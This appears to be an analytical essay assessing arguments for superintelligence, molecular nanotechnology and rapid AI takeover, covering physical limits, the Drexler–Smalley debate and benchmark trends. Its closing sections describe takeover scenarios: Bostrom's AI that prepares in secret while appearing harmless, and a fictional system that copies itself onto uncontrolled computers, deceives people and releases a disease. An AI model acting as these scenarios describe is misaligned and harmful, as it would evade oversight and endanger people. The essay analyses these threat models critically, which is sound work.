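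Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, attacked the idea of a single scale of intelligence on his blog, The Technium. He wrote that if intelligence had one dimension, we could rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla, and that no scientific evidence supports such a ranking. Russell replied with the chimpanzee example. By Kelly's reasoning, nobody could call humans smarter than chimpanzees, because chimpanzees are better at one kind of memory. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, written in autumn 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls a 2017 joke paper "proving" that machines can't be larger than humans because some things are tall and others wide, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person. He also cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in AI systems' scores on any given test.

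That finding is good evidence that skill at one written test goes with skill at others, but weaker evidence about abilities the tests leave out, such as winning a war or holding an alliance together. Chalmers had allowed for this problem by restating his argument without the word "intelligence". In that version, some ability, perhaps programming, improves itself, and other abilities improve with it. He called the strength of that link a substantive open question.

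The psychologist Steven Pinker, to whom Alexander was replying, argues that any intelligent system is limited by its need for knowledge that it can get only from observation and experiment. Suppose a project takes an engineer 100 days, 80 spent thinking and 20 waiting for test results. An engineer who thought ten times as fast would finish in 28 days, and one who thought infinitely fast would still need 20. The gain can't be more than fivefold unless better thinking also reduces the number of tests, which it often does. Pinker's point doesn't undermine the matching and exceeding claims, but anyone who defends the outclassing claim has to explain how a machine would cut the time spent waiting for results.

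### A limit of 10³⁷ processors

Skeptics can also appeal to physics. In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, the physicist Dan Roberts asks how large a computer anyone could possibly build. He wrote the essay as an AI Fellow at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, and he describes AI that answers questions and advances science as the whole point of investing in the field. His employer therefore had a stake in how worried people are about AI, but readers can check his arithmetic.

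Modern AI systems run on processors called GPUs. Roberts considers a standard server with eight of them, which weighs 130 kilograms and fills 0.15 cubic metres. If we keep adding servers at the same density, the mass of the pile grows in proportion to their number, but its radius grows only as the cube root. A black hole forms once the mass is large enough relative to the radius, so a big enough pile must become one. Roberts puts the limit at roughly 10³⁷ GPUs. He says that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was trained on about 10⁴.

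By his figures, this limit is too loose to affect any estimate of the danger from AI. The pile would have about 150 million times the Sun's mass and a radius nearly three times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Turning the entire Earth into servers would yield about 4 × 10²³ GPUs, tens of trillions of times too few to reach the limit.

Other constraints come much earlier. When Roberts wrote, the largest training computers cost about 100 million dollars. If each generation costs ten times as much as the last, he thinks private firms could afford two or three more, and after about five the cost would approach the world's annual economic output. A cluster of eight million GPUs would need as much electricity as New York City uses at its summer peak. Silicon transistors can also shrink by only about another factor of four before heat causes errors.

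Roberts concludes that the physical limit probably doesn't matter to someone who thinks of AI as a technology, even an extremely transformative one, but does matter to someone who imagines an infinitely powerful god. That seems right, and few careful proponents believe in such a god. Chalmers had already conceded that relativity and quantum mechanics rule out an infinite explosion of speed and intelligence, but he replied that the limits are probably far above the human brain. Consistency with physics is therefore weak support for claims about superintelligence, because almost any claim about a large but finite machine is consistent with physics. The limits that physics does impose are also too distant to be reassuring.

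### From possibility to measurement

In September 2026 Tegmark told CBS News, in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, that the idea of superintelligence was old and the new part was "that we're getting so close to being outsmarted". The report noted that nobody had achieved superintelligence yet. Twelve years after the article about particles, Tegmark was making a claim about how close superintelligence is, which researchers can check by measuring what AI systems do.

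METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a system completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put this time horizon at three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent but hardly changed the trend. By May METR had estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks were too short to measure longer horizons reliably.

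FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch released the hardest group, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent and later solved the one problem no AI had solved before. Between the two results, Epoch corrected the set after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The scores therefore come from slightly different tests, but the corrections can't explain so large a rise.

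These results have largely replaced the brain as the reason to believe the matching claim, at least for tasks with a clear goal and a checkable answer. On the grades of support, such tasks have moved from "found in nature" to "demonstrated". Brooks's estimate of hundreds of years now looks far too long for these tasks, though it has held up better for physical and social abilities. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026), Brooks still expects no robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and in January he judged that his 2018 predictions had been, if anything, a little too optimistic.

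Even a very high score is only indirect evidence for the outclassing claim. A time horizon of 16 hours means that a system succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a person two working days. A test that people can write and mark also has a top score, and it can't measure how far a system's ability extends beyond that. Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra. The index compares AI systems with one another, so it doesn't show at what score people could no longer compete.

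Alexander relies on the trend instead. He expects improvement to level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to think it will do so just short of human ability. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus observed that GPT-3 couldn't reliably say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Pinker doubted that larger models would get past such failures, but Alexander correctly predicted that they would. His argument is a good reason to expect systems better than people at most of what the tests cover, but it gives no estimate of how much better they will be or how long that will take.

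The strongest evidence that a machine can exceed the best people at difficult thinking may come from mathematics. Alexander writes that an unreleased OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI made that claim in September 2026, and on 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of them include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. If the main results hold up, the model will have solved problems that generations of mathematicians could not. Pinker's objection is also weakest in mathematics, because mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments. A system that designs drugs or weapons does have to wait for them, and mathematical tests can't measure how much this would slow it down.

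## Molecular nanotechnology

Nobody will know whether a machine that builds things by placing single atoms works until somebody has built one, whereas mathematicians can check a proof at a desk. Scientists have argued since 1959 that the laws of physics allow such machines, which is long enough to judge what the argument has achieved.

### Feynman's lecture

Feynman gave his lecture on miniaturisation on 29 December 1959, at a physics meeting at Caltech. In the version published two months later as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman 1960), he said he would discuss only what was possible according to the laws of physics, not how to do it. He contrasted this with anti-gravity, which would be possible only if the laws are not what we think. Near the end, he said that "the principles of physics, as far as I can see, do not speak against" moving atoms one by one, and that nobody had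 done it because people are too big.

He also described limits. Nobody could put atoms into a chemically unstable arrangement, and very small parts would stick together, so a nut would not fall off its bolt. He joked that by the time physicists could assemble any molecule to order, chemists would have found their own way to make it and the new method would be useless.

Feynman suggested a way to make small machines. An operator would control mechanical hands a quarter of normal size, which would build hands a quarter of their own size, and so on. After six rounds, the hands would be about 4,000 times smaller than normal. If each set of hands made ten copies of the next, the last round would produce a million tiny lathes. By his figures, however, a car shrunk that much would have parts accurate only to about ten atoms, so working with single atoms would require a further method.

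Feynman offered two prizes of 1,000 dollars and expected people to claim them soon. William McLellan won one within a year by using ordinary tools to build an electric motor 1/64 of an inch across. The other, for shrinking a page of text 25,000 times, went unclaimed until Tom Newman won it in 1985. Feynman had good physical reasons to think both feats were possible, but he could infer little from them about how long either would take.

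Proponents often cite Feynman's lecture as a forecast that came true. Toumey (2008), in *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*, asks whether it inspired later discoveries or people have read those discoveries back into it.

### Drexler's calculated machines

Eric Drexler named the idea and later quantified it. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described "assemblers", tiny mobile devices that would bond atoms into chosen patterns. Open Philanthropy quotes his claim that they could build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". Here Drexler goes directly from what physics permits to what a device could do, although he acknowledged in the same book that assemblers could not build some things.

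In *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT, Drexler described a more specific design, a factory in which conveyors would carry small molecules to devices that would press them together so that they bonded in the right place. Making chemical bonds in this way is called mechanosynthesis. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that the evidence for such factories is stronger than the evidence for mobile assemblers.

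Drexler calculated that the devices could position molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometre, less than the width of a carbon atom, and carry out more than a million operations a second. By his figures, a factory could assemble a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and a device that places a million atoms a second places 10¹⁰ of them in 10,000 seconds, so the factory would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. If each device contained a million atoms, together they would weigh about a tenth of a gram. A factory could hold that many, but the estimate assumes that the right reaction happens nearly every time at that speed. Bacterial ribosomes add only about twenty amino acids a second, so the existence proof from biology doesn't cover speeds anywhere near Drexler's.

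Drexler tried to choose designs he could analyse, even when better ones probably existed. For example, he considered computers that used sliding diamond rods, because in 1992 these were easier to analyse than electronic ones of the same size. Yudkowsky and Soares describe later work by others in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. *Nanosystems* contained a rough sketch of a robot arm that would have needed millions of atoms, and a later atom-by-atom design needed only 2,596. In 1998 Robert Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell one thousandth of a millimetre wide. He calculated that a diamond or corundum shell would withstand 100,000 atmospheres, assumed a pressure of only 1,000, and concluded that the cell would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural one of the same volume.

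These calculations provide the third grade of support, step-by-step analysis with numbers, for some parts of a finished factory, such as how strong its components would be and how fast they could move. They don't provide it for the route to the first factory. Drexler's plan was to build molecular machines in solution, use them to gain some control over where reactions happen, and then build better machines with that control. In Machamer and colleagues' terms, this plan is a sketch with stages missing. Freitas's cell has the same gap, since knowing that a diamond shell would be strong isn't enough to know how to make one with pumps in its walls.

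### Drexler and Smalley

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules. The subheading of his September 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, said that we would "never" see Drexler's nanometre-scale robots. Two years later the two men exchanged letters in Chemical & Engineering News. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange as a debate on whether molecular assemblers are physically possible.

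Smalley's first objection was that an assembler's fingers would be too fat. A chemical reaction involves many atoms close together, and an assembler would need a finger to control each one. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they wouldn't all fit. According to the Foresight Institute, he wrote that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers". His second objection was that the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger and could not be released.

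Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His devices would hold whole molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and the bonds between each molecule's atoms would keep those atoms in place. This answers both objections as Smalley first put them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that the objections were to mechanosynthesis and gave no reason to think self-replication impossible.

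Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but argued that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water. He concluded that an assembler that depended on them could not make anything unstable in water, including steel, silicon crystals and titanium. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond by other means. In a 2004 letter reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he added that he knew of no scientist willing to endorse Smalley's claim about water. That claim was too general. Alexander Klibanov had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents containing almost no water, and manufacturers grow diamond from a thin gas.

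Smalley then argued that pushing two molecules together with a robot arm will make them react, but usually not in the desired way. The atoms have to follow a particular path, and he had seen no convincing evidence that more than a few reactions would work reliably under mechanical control. Drexler had already argued that a machine could prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were needed, and that engineers could choose other conditions or another product if one reaction failed.

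This last objection is the best of the four, but letters couldn't settle it because it depends on how many reactions work. A factory may be unable to make most of its own parts if only five do, while Drexler's proposal looks much better if the number is five hundred. Researchers can find out how many work by studying one reaction at a time.

Smalley also asked how a machine would notice that one of its tools was damaged. Drexler answered that a factory would use computers and spare parts, and he referred readers to his book for the details.

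Both men drew conclusions too quickly. Smalley took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as an implicit admission that the idea couldn't work. But Szilard had no working strategy for a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and it proved possible. Drexler suggested that because Smalley relied on imaginary fingers, an observer might suspect that nobody had found a valid criticism. Most tellingly, Drexler quoted Smalley's own remark that when scientists say something is possible, they are probably underestimating how long it will take, but when they say it is impossible, they are probably wrong. This is a better rule than Clarke's first law because it allows for delay.

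### Two reviews

Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, to study the matter. According to the council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), its committee had to determine whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible for manufacturing, and it held a workshop of experts in February 2005. In self-assembly, parts come together without anyone placing them, as proteins do in a cell. According to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the committee found self-assembly feasible for simple devices. Nobody had demonstrated it for complex ones, because errors become more likely as complexity grows.

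The committee wrote four pages about Drexler's kind of manufacturing. According to Open Philanthropy, it identified no specific flaw in his calculations but didn't think anyone could rely on them to predict what future factories would do. In the committee's view, nobody could yet reliably predict the factories' range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency. It recommended funding experiments to test the theoretical models.

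The committee was right to worry about error rates. One of Drexler's designs, a planetary gear, has about 3,500 atoms, so a tool that placed two atoms at a time would need about 1,750 placements. If each placement succeeded 99 percent of the time, the chance of a perfect gear would be about 1 in 40 million. If each succeeded 99.99 percent of the time, that chance would rise to 84 percent. Machines that detect and repair mistakes could tolerate a higher error rate, but only if the repairs work.

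Open Philanthropy reviewed the subject again in 2015, in what it called a shallow investigation, and found no scientific consensus on whether such manufacturing is feasible even in principle. The five people it interviewed generally found some form of it plausible. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another proponent, thought it might take as little as a decade, given substantial money and agreement on how to proceed. The other three expected it to take longer. No focused programme existed in 2015, and none on the scale Drexler and Phoenix had in mind followed, so their forecast is untested. Meanwhile, ethicists were already debating the technology's consequences, and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to this.

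The interviews also revealed a problem for Drexler's plan to start with soft materials such as DNA and protein and use them to build hard machines. The physicist Richard Jones agreed that starting with soft materials was more promising, but doubted that it would lead to hard machines. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, preferred to start with microscopes that push atoms around on hard surfaces. All three thought progress was possible, but no two fully agreed on how to achieve it.

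### What experimenters have done

Most of the experiments that come closest to mechanosynthesis use a scanning probe microscope, which moves a very sharp tip over a surface in a vacuum. The results vary a great deal in how much chemistry they involve:

| Year | Result | Number of atoms | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | IBM researchers slid xenon atoms over nickel to spell the company's initials | 35 | −269 °C |
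| 2003 | A group in Osaka pulled single silicon atoms out of a silicon surface and put them back, by mechanical force alone | one at a time | −195 °C |
| 2008 | Osaka researchers and colleagues wrote "Si" by swapping silicon atoms into a layer of tin | about a dozen | room temperature |
| 2011 | Moriarty's group flipped pairs of silicon atoms from one position to another by force alone | two at a time | −268 °C |
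| 2016 | A group in Delft stored a kilobyte of data by moving gaps in a layer of chlorine on copper | about 8,000 gaps | −196 °C |
| 2017 | A group in Alberta attached single hydrogen atoms to chosen silicon atoms by force alone | one at a time | −269 °C |

The two experiments that moved the most atoms involved the least chemistry. Xenon barely bonds to nickel, and the Delft group used an electric current to shift chlorine atoms into neighbouring gaps. When researchers make or break strong bonds by force, they handle a few atoms at a time, on a flat surface and usually near absolute zero. In 2025 CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, reported reversing the usual arrangement, so that molecules fixed to silicon repeatedly pulled hydrogen atoms off the microscope's tip. None of these experiments built a three-dimensional part such as a gear.

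The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of proponents, lists what is still needed in *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*. The list includes seven demonstrations for experimenters, all using force alone and preferably on diamond. The first two are removing a hydrogen atom and adding one, which experimenters have arguably now done, though on silicon. The other five are placing a pair of carbon atoms, performing two reactions in a row at one site, carrying out a repeatable sequence that builds a new structure, building a solid three-dimensional object, and building one with a curved, strained shell.

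The Collaboration was an effort by Freitas, Ralph Merkle and others in the early 2000s to turn Drexler's ideas into a working factory. Its members planned to finish the first three of four stages by 2023 and sell factories by 2030. Almost all their published work was theoretical. In one study they simulated a germanium-tipped tool that would place two carbon atoms on diamond. The atoms bonded to the diamond easily, but pulling the tool away with the atoms still attached to it took less energy than leaving them behind. The tool left them behind only one time in five, and a version with silicon always failed. In a later paper, the group claimed success every time with a better simulation. The calculations also showed that two of these tools would fuse if their tips met, and that a stray hydrogen atom picked up from one tool could ruin another.

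Moriarty's was the only experimental group in the Collaboration. He had publicly criticised the idea in 2004 but thought the research worth doing. The simulations had treated the difficulty as one of tool design, but his group's first problem was imaging the surface. Only one team in the world had ever imaged the atoms on the relevant diamond surface, and without an image nobody could tell whether a placement had worked. After ten months the group gave up on diamond and switched to silicon, which is much easier to image, and got the 2011 result.

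According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, a tip also has to return to the same spot to within 0.2 to 0.5 ångströms, while neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 1.5 ångströms apart. In a typical very good vacuum, a stray atom or molecule would spoil an exposed tip after about 1,000 seconds. The Collaboration suggests working inside a tiny sealed box, which would have to be built but would probably work, since it would contain on average less than one stray molecule.

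The soft route has advanced further. Chemists in Britain have made a molecular arm that responds to changes in the surrounding solution by picking up another molecule, moving it to a different site and releasing it. Biologists can fold DNA into boxes, flasks and other chosen shapes. These structures show that people can design machinery at this scale, but they are made of soft materials and don't copy themselves.

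### "Diamondoid bacteria"

Yudkowsky has used molecular nanotechnology for more than two decades to illustrate what a superintelligence could do. In 1999 he guessed that it would arrive by 2010. In a 2022 essay he described a superintelligence that makes a small factory out of proteins and then uses it to build tiny self-copying machines, which he called "diamondoid bacteria". He offered this as a lower bound and said a superintelligence could probably do something better.

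A computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym looked into the idea in 2023. The phrase seems to be Yudkowsky's own and doesn't appear in the scientific literature. To most chemists, "diamondoid" means a family of molecules whose carbon atoms form cages like fragments of diamond, but advocates of molecular nanotechnology also use it for any very strong, stiff material. After going through the Collaboration's papers and writing to Moriarty, the physicist guessed that Drexler's factories are at least 60 years away at the present rate of research, if they are ever built.

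Several readers objected that this was beside the point, because the question for AI is what a superintelligence could do. One of them wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem within a few years. The discussion that followed produced an unusually clear set of credences:

| Claim | The investigator | The critic |
|---|---|---|
| Physics allows a general-purpose, self-copying factory made of diamondoid | 0 to 10 percent | about 80 percent |
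| Physics allows a self-copying machine, of any material, that is more impressive than bacteria | above 95 percent | about 95 percent (for a dramatically more impressive one) |
| A million superintelligences would build something like a very powerful nanofactory | probably not within a year | about 50 percent |
| It would be made of diamondoid | not given | about 5 percent |

The first two rows concern the same investigator and differ only because of the description. Dropping the word "diamondoid" raises the investigator's credence in physical possibility from at most 10 percent to at least 95 percent. Learning for certain that physics allows *some* replicator more impressive than bacteria would therefore hardly change the investigator's credence that anyone will build one, but learning for certain that physics allows a diamondoid factory would make the investigator at least ten times as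 confident that anyone will build that.

A scientist can doubt whether physics allows a diamondoid factory even though nobody can name a law against it. The factory would need a complete set of reactions to make each of its own parts, and the laws of quantum mechanics together determine whether such a set exists. If it doesn't, those laws forbid the factory, even if nobody can tell this just by looking at the equations.

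Another reader pointed out that stiffness was the main advantage of diamondoid machines, since stiff parts can put molecules exactly where they should go each time. Softer machines would depend on random motion and constant repair, as living cells do, and designing them might be no easier than designing diamondoid ones. A replicator slightly hardier than a bacterium would satisfy the second row of the table, and the investigator had no idea how far beyond bacteria physics allows machines to go. So we can't apply the credence for the broad claim to the abilities described in the narrow one.

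Yudkowsky replied that he had mostly switched to saying "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people think of how hard it is to build diamond. The investigator answered that covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, are the most common bonds in organic chemistry and that ordinary bacteria are full of them. Yudkowsky presumably meant that covalent bonds would replace the much weaker forces that hold a folded protein in shape.

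Readers also argued about whether the general claim becomes less credible when the example fails. One compared it to a passenger's repeated warning that a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are sound, the passenger says that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. This reader thought the passenger might be right, but that the prediction should be trusted a little less. Another reader replied that the warning had always been about a saboteur, and that the boilers were only one example of what a saboteur might do.

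If one example fails, how much less we should trust the argument depends on what the examples have in common, as with the twenty routes to the sea-floor city. If those routes were independent, losing one would lower the overall chance only from 64 to 62 percent. But if diamondoid machines are hard because nobody can get complicated molecular machinery right without years of trial and error, the same difficulty probably affects many of the other examples, and the failure of the best-studied one should lower the overall chance by more.

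### Thinking and testing

Yudkowsky and Soares address this difficulty in their supplement, where they admit that early superintelligent systems might be unable to build anything near the physical limits. Their best guess is that such systems could, because the problem seems "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and the testing needn't take very long. Their nanotechnology case needs this premise to connect what physics allows to what an AI could build, and with it the argument would hold even if human engineers made no progress for a century.

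They give two kinds of reasons. The first is that living things are a poor guide to what deliberate design could achieve. They argue that evolution never made diamond machinery for the same reason it never rerouted the giraffe's nerve, which is that it could not get there in small steps. A molecular arm does nothing until it is complete. Freely turning wheels are simple and useful, but as far as they know evolution has produced them only three times, all at the scale of molecules. Evolution also favours proteins held in shape by weak forces, because small mutations can then change their shape slightly without ruining them, but a designer who can plan ahead does not need that tolerance.

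This is a good answer to the skeptic, but weak forces also make it easier to release parts. The investigator observed that a builder has to pick parts up and then let them go, which would be hard for a bricklayer with glue on his gloves. The germanium tool had trouble letting go. A factory made of strongly bonded parts still needs some way to release what it is holding.

Their other reason is that they expect superintelligent systems to think at least 10,000 times as fast as people. To such a system, a week spent waiting for a test result would be like nearly two centuries. It would have plenty of time to extract everything it could from each result and plan the next test.

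If the system could also predict exactly how any arrangement of atoms would behave, it would hardly need tests. Physicists have known the basic equation, Schrödinger's, since 1926, but it is hard to solve because every electron affects every other. If we represent space as a grid with ten points in each direction, each electron has 1,000 possible positions. A small piece of salt crystal with 28 electrons then has 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, joint arrangements, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

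Physicists therefore use approximations. The investigator gives illustrative running times for two common ones on a 128-core computer:

| Electrons simulated | Faster method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | under 2 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

In a test on the band gap, an energy that determines how well a material conducts electricity, the faster method was often wrong by a factor of two or more. The best version of the slower method was still off by 8 percent for diamond. Drexler's gear has roughly 10,000 electrons that take part in bonding, which puts it in the last row. The computation needed for the slower, more accurate method grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons, so a computer a million times as powerful could handle only about 32 times as many.

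A designer doesn't need the exact calculation of everything that these figures rule out. The chemistry of one placement involves perhaps a few dozen atoms, which a computer can simulate accurately while treating the rest of the machine more crudely. Engineers also leave safety margins, as Freitas did with his shell. People have been wrong before about which problems need impossible amounts of computing. Yudkowsky recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins with great accuracy by learning patterns, without solving Schrödinger's equation.

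However, AlphaFold's developers trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured over half a century. No comparable collection of measurements exists for reactions that place carbon on diamond. A system could train on simulated reactions instead, but it would also learn the simulations' errors. An AI system might well need far fewer measurements than people do, but it would probably have to make some itself, starting with the one Moriarty's group failed to make.

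The dispute is mostly about how many rounds of testing must happen one after another. If there are 500 and each takes a week, the work takes almost ten years, however fast the system thinks. If careful thought cuts this to 20, it takes less than five months. Running many experiments at once helps only where they don't depend on each other's results. The investigator thought that building an automated laboratory would take more than a few years. The critic thought that a million superintelligences, with a whole country's people working for them, might do it in less than a year. Neither had a measurement to go on, and the history of the field is poor evidence because it records how people with small budgets worked. It would be useful to test how many experimental rounds AI systems need in areas of chemistry where human researchers have kept good records.

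Anna and Ben, who disagreed about the sea-floor city, would probably disagree here too. If Anna expects 500 rounds and Ben expects 20, they can both accept every calculation in *Nanosystems* and still assign very different probabilities to a superintelligence having such factories within a year.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that their guess about nanotechnology isn't critical to the book's argument. In the book's scenario of how an AI system might win control, they deliberately gave the AI no general ability to build with atomic precision. Showing that diamondoid factories are impossible would therefore not refute the book. But they also write that a superintelligence would probably have an utterly overwhelming technological advantage, and nanotechnology is their main example supporting that claim.

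## Rapid AI takeover

The takeover in Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't depend on any technology whose physical possibility is disputed. An AI system copies itself onto new computers, gets hold of money, deceives people and spreads a disease. People or software have already done each of these things on a smaller scale.

A rapid takeover is a series of events, like a coup, whereas superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology are kinds of machine, and a scientist can ask whether any arrangement of atoms would work as their proponents describe. Small groups of soldiers have seized whole countries in a day or two, so no law of physics prevents a small group from taking power quickly. Almost anyone who considers the question will put P(K) close to 1, so learning K can hardly raise their credence in a takeover. The dispute is about how fast an AI system could gain power and what everyone else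 would do in the meantime.

The time a takeover needs also depends on when people notice it. A system that prepared in secret for three years and then seized control in a weekend would leave no time for a response. If it prepared openly, it would have to overcome whatever governments did in those three years.

### Two takeover stories

Bostrom gave the best-known account in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his formula, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort and skill going into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. Once the system does most of this work itself, that effort and skill grow with its intelligence. If the difficulty stays the same, its intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If the difficulty doubles every time its intelligence does, the system improves only at a steady pace. Bostrom called the rise from human level to superintelligence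 fast if it took minutes, hours or days, and slow if it took decades or centuries.

Speed matters to him partly because the same head start gives a larger lead in ability when progress is faster. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its rivals. If AI systems double in ability every two years, its system is about 19 percent more capable than theirs. If they double every week, six months is 26 doublings, and its system is about 67 million times as capable.

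Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. First, people build a system that still depends on them for most improvements. Second, the system becomes better at AI research than they are and improves itself quickly. Third, it prepares in secret while appearing harmless. Fourth, it acts openly, but only when it no longer needs to hide. Bostrom illustrates the last phase with molecular nanotechnology, which makes that part of the scenario easy to criticize.

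Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem. Their fictional system, Sable, copies itself onto computers its developer doesn't control, works through people who don't know whom they are helping, and arranges the release of an engineered disease. It doesn't kill everyone at once because it still needs people to run the power stations and factories.

The story is useful against a skeptic who thinks a takeover would require impossible machines. It is much weaker evidence that a takeover is likely, since every added detail makes a story less probable. Yudkowsky and Soares offer it as one example among many, but the examples, like the routes to the sea-floor city, share requirements. Some system has to seek control, be capable enough to get it, and avoid being stopped too early.

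### The chess engine

When skeptics ask how exactly an AI system would win, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody needs to know this to expect that it would. A person who plays a top chess engine can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves. Anyone who could predict them would play as well as the engine. Yudkowsky made the same argument in 2008, using the former world champion Garry Kasparov instead of an engine.

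The chess analogy is a good answer to a skeptic who demands to know the exact moves an AI would make. But chess players can predict a loss to an engine because ratings summarise a long record of results in a game whose rules everyone knows. The rating formula turns the gap between two players into an expected score, so a player rated 800 points below an engine should expect about one point from a hundred games. No AI system has a record of contests against governments, armies and companies.

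The rules of chess also give both sides equal forces and one move at a time. An engine with only its king left loses to a club player with a king and queen, and people would already have the power stations, chip factories and weapons at the start of a contest with an AI system. An engine that thinks a million times faster than its opponent still has to wait its turn, as an AI system would have to wait for a delivery or a laboratory result.

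Skill also has to matter in the game. Nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, however clever they are. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) makes a similar point about comparing humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled the fate of mice.

Proponents can reply that the real world has no fixed rules, which helps the cleverer side because it may find moves that nobody else knew were available. A common example is the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which the Aztecs could not have guessed what guns and horses would do. But the Spanish also had tens of thousands of local allies and benefited from a smallpox epidemic, and the conquest still took about two years. Superior technology clearly helped, but the example doesn't show how far a few hundred soldiers would have got with it on their own.

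The chess argument therefore supports the claim that if an AI system opposed us and were as much better than us at gaining power as chess engines are at chess, we would probably lose. Someone who puts the chance of losing to such a system at 90 percent, and the chance that one will exist and oppose us at 10 percent, should put the chance of losing in this way at 9 percent. Most skeptics doubt the 10 percent figure, and chess engines provide no evidence about it.

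### Limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), considers how much intelligence can achieve in a given time. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in people believing that AI will be both powerful and manageable. He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five things that would still hold it back:

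- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments slow down changes that are technically possible.
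- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable.

Physical law is one of five limits, and the other four can stop a plan that breaks no law of physics. If chaos doubles the error in a forecast every two days, halving the error in the starting measurements extends the forecast by two days, and making the measurements a thousand times more accurate extends it by only about twenty.

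Amodei thinks these limits rule out a world transformed within seconds or days, and he writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He is just as critical of the view that superhuman AI would add very little. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He thinks such delays suggest that cleverer researchers would find things much sooner, and he guesses that many more talented researchers could speed up major discoveries in biology tenfold or more. He also expects AI systems to find ways around most of the limits over time, though not around physical laws.

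Amodei wrote the list for a system that respects the law and tries to help. A hostile system would not wait for clinical trials or care whether a disease it released was safe. But people would try to stop it, which they mostly wouldn't do to a system that cures cancer. The speed of the outside world and the need for data limit both kinds of system. Amodei doesn't treat the list as a reason to relax. In a later essay on risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he uses the same definition of powerful AI and describes it as the level that raises concerns for civilisation.

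### How quickly AI spreads

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect change in the outside world to be slower still. *Lab vs. Life*, a blog post about their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, quotes them as saying that AI's economic and social effects will be slow, "on the timescale of decades". They divide technological progress into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, making a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

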